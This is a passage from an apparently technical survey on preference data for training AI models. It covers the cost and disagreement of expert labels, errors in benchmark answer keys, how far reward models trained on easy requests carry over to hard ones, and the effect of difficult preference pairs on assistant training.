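The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily express, but they described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some descriptions may have been rationalizations. The model was small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same criteria. The study therefore can't show that rubrics fail in general, but it suggests that preferences are still useful for judgments like these, because an expert can choose the better proposal without being able to explain why.

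### What expert time costs

Each *ProfBench* task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and 15 to 60 criteria and scoring three answers. The 80 tasks therefore took between 800 and 1,600 hours. The project relied on only 38 experts, although the hourly pay was often higher than for a full-time job in the same field. It limited each expert to five tasks to keep the prompts diverse. Once the rubrics exist, running the test with an automated judge costs about $12.

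Experts need a lot of time for each comparison. For *GDPval*, each one took more than an hour. *GDPval* collected nine comparisons per task on 220 tasks, or 1,980 for each model. If experts made each comparison separately, testing a single model would take one person about a year of full-time work. At the same rate, one person would need nearly 60 years to make as many comparisons as Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data contains, although ranking several answers together would reduce that.

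OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to their 71% agreement with one another. This makes automatic grading attractive, although 71% is a low standard to match. The gap was much wider on SciArena's questions, where the best automated judge agreed with researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 82% of the time.

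Because of these costs, it makes sense to spend experts' time on prompts where their knowledge makes the most difference. A specialist adds little to a choice between two birthday poems. Cheaper raters could send experts only the comparisons they can't judge themselves, provided the company pays them for saying so.

### Experts' disagreements and tastes

Experts can disagree even when neither answer contains a mistake. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of working Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as how many comments they had or how far they were divided into functions. Three experts from a pool of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one program to a strong preference for the other.

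Two experts' ratings differed by an average of 1.74 points, and by 1.93 points for comments. If both had rated at random, with each point on the scale equally likely, the average difference would have been 1.94. One expert's rating was therefore a poor predictor of what another would prefer.

Mokhova and colleagues treat this disagreement as taste, since they deliberately chose differences that don't affect whether the code is correct. It would be a mistake to call the minority's choices label errors or to train every user's assistant on the majority's choice. A beginner, for example, may want comments that an experienced programmer finds distracting. The disagreement is weak evidence about how well experts find bugs.

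Experts may also want different things from an answer than the people who will use it. In MedArena's questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons clinicians gave for their preferences concerned presentation and clarity. The clinicians had to guess what a patient would find clear. For a leaflet about a new drug, a pharmacist could check the facts and patients could judge whether they understand it. A single preference label from either group would mix accuracy with clarity or leave one out.

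### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can also be wrong about the facts, and their mistakes matter more as models improve. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine answers marked incorrect on six physics benchmarks. For three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 apparent errors to a faulty question, reference answer or grading program. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

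These counts exaggerate how often such benchmarks are wrong, because the physicists examined only questions that one strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on every attempt. But the problem also affects questions that experts write from scratch. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of materials, the physicists repaired 29 questions or reference answers and dropped one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Some repairs only made an assumption explicit and didn't correct the physics.

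A developer who trained a model on a faulty answer key would penalize it for correct answers, a form of label error. Having three experts solve each problem independently would help but would triple the cost.

A typical problem in *TheoPhysEval* would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring fields much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

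The disagreement between the model and the answer key showed the experts where to look again. Comparing the two is an easy way to find errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model and the expert share. It also requires an expert who is willing to recheck a solution and able to tell which answer is right.

Experts may remain better at choosing questions than at grading answers. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents asked to invent physics problems focus on details that people may find uninteresting. A physicist may recognize a worthwhile problem without knowing its solution, but a project that accepts only problems with known solutions would reject that problem.

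## Do preferences learned on easier requests carry over to harder ones?

Hard requests are scarce in most preference data, and expert judgments of them are expensive. A developer could accept this shortage if a reward model trained mainly on everyday requests also scored specialist answers well. It might, because developers build reward models from language models already trained on large amounts of code, law and medicine. If it did, the third premise would fail. The fourth would fail if the assistant handled hard requests well even though its reward model scored the answers inaccurately.

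### One base model and four datasets

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained four reward models from the same language model, Llama 3 70B, each on a different dataset. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The reasoning part of RewardBench covers mathematics and code.

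| Training data | Prompts | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Written by raters | 94.4% | 65.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Written by volunteers | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| HelpSteer | Business requests about documents | 93.3% | 54.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly from ChatGPT users, with code filtered out | 91.3% | 90.7% |

The HelpSteer2 model had the best reasoning score of the four, even though its preference data contained little or no code. Wang and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggested that learning to prefer factually correct answers had carried over to reasoning. The HelpSteer model, whose training prompts were the longest and most businesslike, did little better than guessing. So a reward model isn't simply limited to judging the subjects covered by its training prompts.

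The 24-point gap between the Anthropic and OpenAssistant models is consistent with the worry about rater-written prompts, since Anthropic's raters had to judge the answers to their own prompts, while OpenAssistant's volunteers could write prompts without ranking the replies. But the datasets also differ in many other ways. Models from 2021 and 2022 wrote Anthropic's answers, while people wrote OpenAssistant's. One person rated each answer in HelpSteer, and at least three rated each answer in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues also credit some of HelpSteer2's success to their training method, which trains the model to predict ratings for five qualities instead of a single preference.

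The benchmark's mathematics problems also have a formatting flaw. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after an "Answer" heading. A reward model could do very well or very badly on these problems depending on which format it scores higher, whether or not it can follow the mathematics. Some of the 24 points may therefore reflect a preference for one format. Nvidia later stopped using RewardBench, partly because of such clues and partly because the best models were scoring above 95%.

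### What the specialists' data added

HelpSteer3 allows a closer comparison, because Nvidia collected all its parts under similar rules and trained reward models on different combinations of them. It tested these on JudgeBench, where one answer to each question is correct and the other isn't. The published percentages fit a test of 350 comparisons, 42 of them about coding, so they can be turned back into counts:

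| Training data | Knowledge (of 154) | Reasoning (of 98) | Mathematics (of 56) | Coding (of 42) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 98 | 75 | 46 | 25 | 244 (69.7%) |
| General, STEM and code | 109 | 75 | 46 | 28 | 258 (73.7%) |
| STEM | 97 | 74 | 42 | 28 | 241 (68.9%) |
| Code | 114 | 68 | 47 | 23 | 252 (72.0%) |
| General, STEM and multilingual | 101 | 70 | 47 | 30 | 248 (70.9%) |

Adding the specialists' STEM and code data to the general data raised the number of correct comparisons by 14, eleven about knowledge and three about coding. The coding score rose from 59.5% to 66.7%, but three extra comparisons out of 42 could easily be luck, since the standard error of a score near 60% on so few items is about 7.6 points. The standard error for the whole test is about 2.4 points, so even the overall gain of four points is uncertain. The combined data also had about three-quarters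 more samples than the general data alone, and more data of any kind might have helped.

The reward model trained only on code had the worst coding score in the table, 54.8%, and the best knowledge score. A model trained on a combination without the code part got 30 coding comparisons right, as many as the model trained on the full dataset. These differences are small too, but they don't suggest that a reward model needs code preferences to judge code.

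Nvidia's researchers blame their guidelines for code raters, which covered comments and style, while JudgeBench counts only whether the program is correct. A second test, RM-Bench, supports this explanation. It varies answers' length and formatting separately from their correctness. The reward model trained on code alone chose the better answer 94.0% of the time when that answer also had the advantage in style, but only 52.2% of the time when the worse answer had it.

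The reward model trained on general, STEM and code data had a similar weakness. Length affected its choices even though it was trained on many preferences from qualified people. When both answers were concise, it chose the correct one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the incorrect answer was longer. For a reward model trained only on the multilingual data, accuracy fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

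### Ability and standards

To score an answer, a reward model needs the ability to interpret it and a standard for judging it. Suppose the model compares two reviews of the forty-page lease. One is pleasant to read but misses the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early, while the other is clumsy but mentions the clause. The model needs enough legal knowledge to detect the omission and a standard that penalizes it more than clumsy prose.

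A model can get much of the ability from pretraining, which includes leases and writing about leases. The standard depends more on the preference data. From comparisons of recipes, a model might learn a standard that suits leases, such as that a serious omission outweighs good style, or one that doesn't, such as that short, cheerful answers are better than careful ones. HelpSteer3's code results show this risk even within a single subject, because raters and test designers wanted different things from a program.

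Most research on moving from easy to hard tasks measures whether a model can answer hard questions, so it gives more evidence about the model's ability than about its standards for a good answer.

### Learning from easy questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave language models solved examples of easy questions and tested the models on hard ones. The four sets of questions covered school science, college science, general knowledge and arithmetic. The researchers mostly defined difficulty in human terms, such as school grade, an expert's rating or the number of steps in the solution.

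They compared easy examples with hard examples and with none:

share of the gap recovered = (score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

For instance, if a model scored 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones (invented figures), the easy examples would recover 80% of the gap. In the experiments, easy examples usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. The result held for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

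In many of these tests, Hase and colleagues put only eight or ten solved questions into the prompt, which is far too few to teach a model college physics. They conclude that the easy examples brought out knowledge the model already had. The examples did more than show the format, because trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results. But the researchers couldn't check whether the models had seen the test questions during pretraining, so some of the apparent transfer might be memorization.

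The examples helped less when they were much easier than the test. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Hase and colleagues also tested what happens when hard questions have more wrong labels than easy ones, as they often do in practice. When they deliberately mislabeled 10% of the easy training questions and 20% of the hard ones, training on easy high-school questions led to better results on college questions than training on college questions did. This supports letting raters keep to what they can judge, at least where the model already has the knowledge and each question has a correct answer.

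A later study found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated questions by how thousands of language models had done on them. They used a formula from educational testing, which gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that a question takes the place of one of the answers. If the AI model's ability equals the question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

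They divided each of six benchmarks into ten groups of increasing difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the others. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes the fine-tuned model did worse than it had before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighboring groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half.

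Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for models. They found little correlation between the two kinds of difficulty. For rater-written prompts, though, human difficulty is the kind that matters, because a rater avoids a question about drug interactions when it is hard for the rater, regardless of how hard it is for a model. Their experiments also left less room for improvement, since they started from models that companies had already trained to follow instructions. Some training groups were also small, with only 117 questions each in one benchmark of 1,170.

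Hard requests can also differ from easy ones in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models on larger versions of the problems they had trained on, such as plans with more steps. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning helped on the larger problems. But when the test presented the same procedures in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative. A two-line question about a medicine and a ten-page discharge summary differ in both form and difficulty. Results from short questions that only get harder may therefore overstate how much training on easy requests helps with requests like the discharge summary.

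### Reward models trained on easy mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained the reward models to judge solutions to easy problems (levels 1–3), often one step at a time. They then used the reward models to help a language model with hard problems (levels 4–5), for which they supplied no answers.

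One method was to generate many solutions and use the reward model to weigh them. This gave more correct final answers than a simple majority vote, especially on the hard problems. Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. A reward model trained on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each interview-level problem. Of the chosen programs, 10.7% passed every test, compared with 6.0% when the language model wrote only one program per problem.

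They also used the reward models in reinforcement learning, which is closer to how developers train assistants. On one training set, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. The percentages imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the gain on hard problems was three problems. On the other training set, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or about seven problems.

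Including hard problems in the reinforcement learning sometimes made the language model worse at solving them. With a repeated form of direct preference optimization (DPO), the model solved 16.0% of hard problems when it was trained only on easy ones. When it was trained on both, with only the reward model judging its answers to the hard ones, it solved 10.7%, fewer than before reinforcement learning. This didn't happen with proximal policy optimization. A reward model can therefore be good enough to help choose among finished solutions but too unreliable to guide training.

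Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case, because a step that breaks the rules of algebra is wrong however hard the problem is. In professional advice, the standard can change with difficulty. A good answer to a simple tax question may be a single figure, while a good answer to a difficult one may have to explain which facts are missing and why an exact figure would be misleading. A reward model that has learned to prefer definite answers could therefore score answers to the simple question correctly but misjudge answers to the difficult one.

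In a related line of work, a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. Hase and colleagues describe a 2023 study of this kind by Burns and others, who called it weak-to-strong generalization. The data in that setup includes hard tasks with unreliable labels, so the study addresses label error. Sun and colleagues instead studied training with reliable labels on easy tasks and none on hard ones, which is closer to the problem of missing requests. Good results in one setting don't guarantee good results in the other.

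### Can difficult pairs do harm?

Collecting more hard comparisons may not produce a better assistant. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that preference pairs can be too difficult for the model. To measure difficulty, they trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and calculated the models' loss on the other half. They counted a pair as difficult if its loss was high, meaning the models favored the rejected answer or barely favored the chosen one.

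They then trained assistants on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, starting with the easiest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares assistants' answers, Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 12.5% with the full dataset to 28.9% with the easier half. Llama 3 8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%.

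But a pair that is difficult in this sense doesn't necessarily involve a hard request. In one of the most difficult pairs, the user asks the assistant to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does only that, while the chosen one also adds a long, unrequested description of the scenery. Almost any rater could judge this pair, and the label looks wrong.

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained the harm by reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance didn't improve, so they concluded that mislabeling wasn't the main cause. But the test can't rule out substantial label error, because reversing every label also made the correct ones wrong. If a quarter of the labels were wrong before the change, for example, three-quarters would have been wrong after it.

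Leaving out the difficult pairs also lowered all four assistants' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with training on the full dataset. Mistral's score fell from 30.4% to 14.5%, and the others lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues explain that many of the difficult pairs involved mathematics. They also found that Mistral often gave the right answer in a chatty format that the grading program didn't accept. Including another 10% of the pairs raised its score to 28.6%. This is some of the more direct evidence that gaps in preference data can affect an assistant, although an unknown part of Mistral's loss came from format alone.

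In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend the opposite. DPO implicitly gives each answer a score, based on how much more likely it has become during training. They ranked pairs by the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and trained on the 10% with the lowest difference. Gao's loss rises as this difference falls, so the two teams used nearly the same measure of difficulty. Yet training on the hardest tenth often matched or beat training on all the pairs.

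The two results are hard to reconcile. On UltraFeedback, which both teams used, Qi and colleagues raised an assistant's win rate from 16.8% to 19.5%, though the advantage disappeared after an adjustment for answer length. The results may differ because Qi's team ranked the pairs with a separate model that had already completed preference training, while Gao's team trained its ranking models on the same dataset, and a pair that is difficult for one model may be easy for another.

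Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on only the most difficult tenth of the pairs in the Skywork dataset, which lowered the RewardBench reasoning score from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random tenth lowered it almost as much, to 63.4%, so most of the drop probably came from having less data. Neither team measured how hard the requests were for people, so their results are a poor reason for a company to avoid collecting specialist requests.

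### From the reward model to the assistant

Nvidia also tested how its reward models affected an assistant. It trained Llama 3.3 70B with reinforcement learning in separate runs, each using a different reward model. The older reward model in the table comes from Nvidia's work on HelpSteer2, whose prompts excluded code.

| Reward model | Arena Hard | WildBench, coding | WildBench, data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
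| None (starting assistant) | 62.4 | 51.7 | 48.2 |
| Older Nvidia model | 80.7 | 57.6 | 53.4 |
| HelpSteer3 general, STEM and code | 87.0 | 62.0 | 52.5 |
| HelpSteer3 multilingual | 69.8 | 54.7 | 50.8 |

(Arena Hard has 500 challenging prompts from Chatbot Arena. WildBench has 1,024 varied requests from real use.)

The assistant got better at coding even with the older reward model. This counts against a strong version of the fourth premise, that an assistant can't improve at a kind of request missing from the preference data. The assistant improved more with the newer reward model, which had trained on code preferences, so the missing prompts may have limited its improvement with the older one. But the newer reward model also had more training data and a different starting model. Nvidia also took the prompts for reinforcement learning from each reward model's training data, so the assistant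 practiced on more code with the newer one.

Data analysis improved less than coding, and the assistant stayed well behind GPT-4o, which scored 57.3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests its dataset may contain too few data analysis tasks. This explanation would fit the argument about missing requests, but Nvidia didn't test it by adding more of these tasks.

The multilingual reward model had the best RM-Bench score in its class, 82.4%, compared with 79.9% for the one trained on general, STEM and code data. But it improved the assistant the least. A reward model's test score therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in training, so evidence for the third premise can't replace evidence for the fourth.

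In earlier work at Nvidia, a gap in the prompts may have made an assistant worse. After Wang and colleagues trained an assistant with proximal policy optimization on HelpSteer2's prompts, its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. They suspected that the assistant had become worse at multiple-choice questions because HelpSteer2 had too few of them. Yet DPO on the same dataset raised the score to 63.2%, so if the missing prompts contributed to the fall, they did so only in combination with the training method. Meta also cited the training method to explain why Llama 3 still handled long documents well.

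### An experiment on who writes the prompts

These comparisons change the subject, difficulty or amount of data, usually along with other factors. To isolate the effect of who writes the prompts, researchers would need one set of prompts from raters who expected to judge the answers and another from users with their own purposes. The same models would answer both sets, and the same experts would label all the answer pairs, with enough time to do so carefully. The researchers would then train one reward model on each set, using the same base model and equal numbers of pairs, and test both on new specialist requests whose answers other experts had labeled.

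The same models would write the answers and the same experts would label them, so any difference between the two reward models would have to come from the prompts. The researchers could also have the raters label the answers to their own prompts and train a third reward model on those labels. Comparing it with the model trained on the experts' labels for the same pairs would show how much harm label error does.

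Repeating the comparison with users' and raters' prompts matched for subject and length would also show whether those two factors explain the difference. If they do, a company could fix the problem by assigning raters a wider range of subjects and supplying documents. If they don't, users' prompts would contain something else that assignments don't reproduce, such as mistaken assumptions or missing details.

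The test would have to be much larger than JudgeBench's coding section. If the reward models are right about 70% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly 2,000 comparisons for each model. Having both models score the same pairs would reduce that number. With 42 comparisons, the difference would have to be about 28 points to be detected as reliably. Two thousand expert judgments would be affordable for short questions about medicines, but much less so for long tasks like GDPval's.

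The last step would be to train an assistant with each reward model, using the same prompts for reinforcement learning, and have experts compare the results. Without this step, the experiment would test only the third premise.

Neither Nvidia's experiments nor the studies of easy and hard questions set preferences learned from rater-written prompts against those learned from users' prompts. Nvidia took HelpSteer3's prompts from users, so its experiments with different parts of that dataset included no rater-written prompts. OpenAI had both kinds for InstructGPT but trained the reward model on them together.
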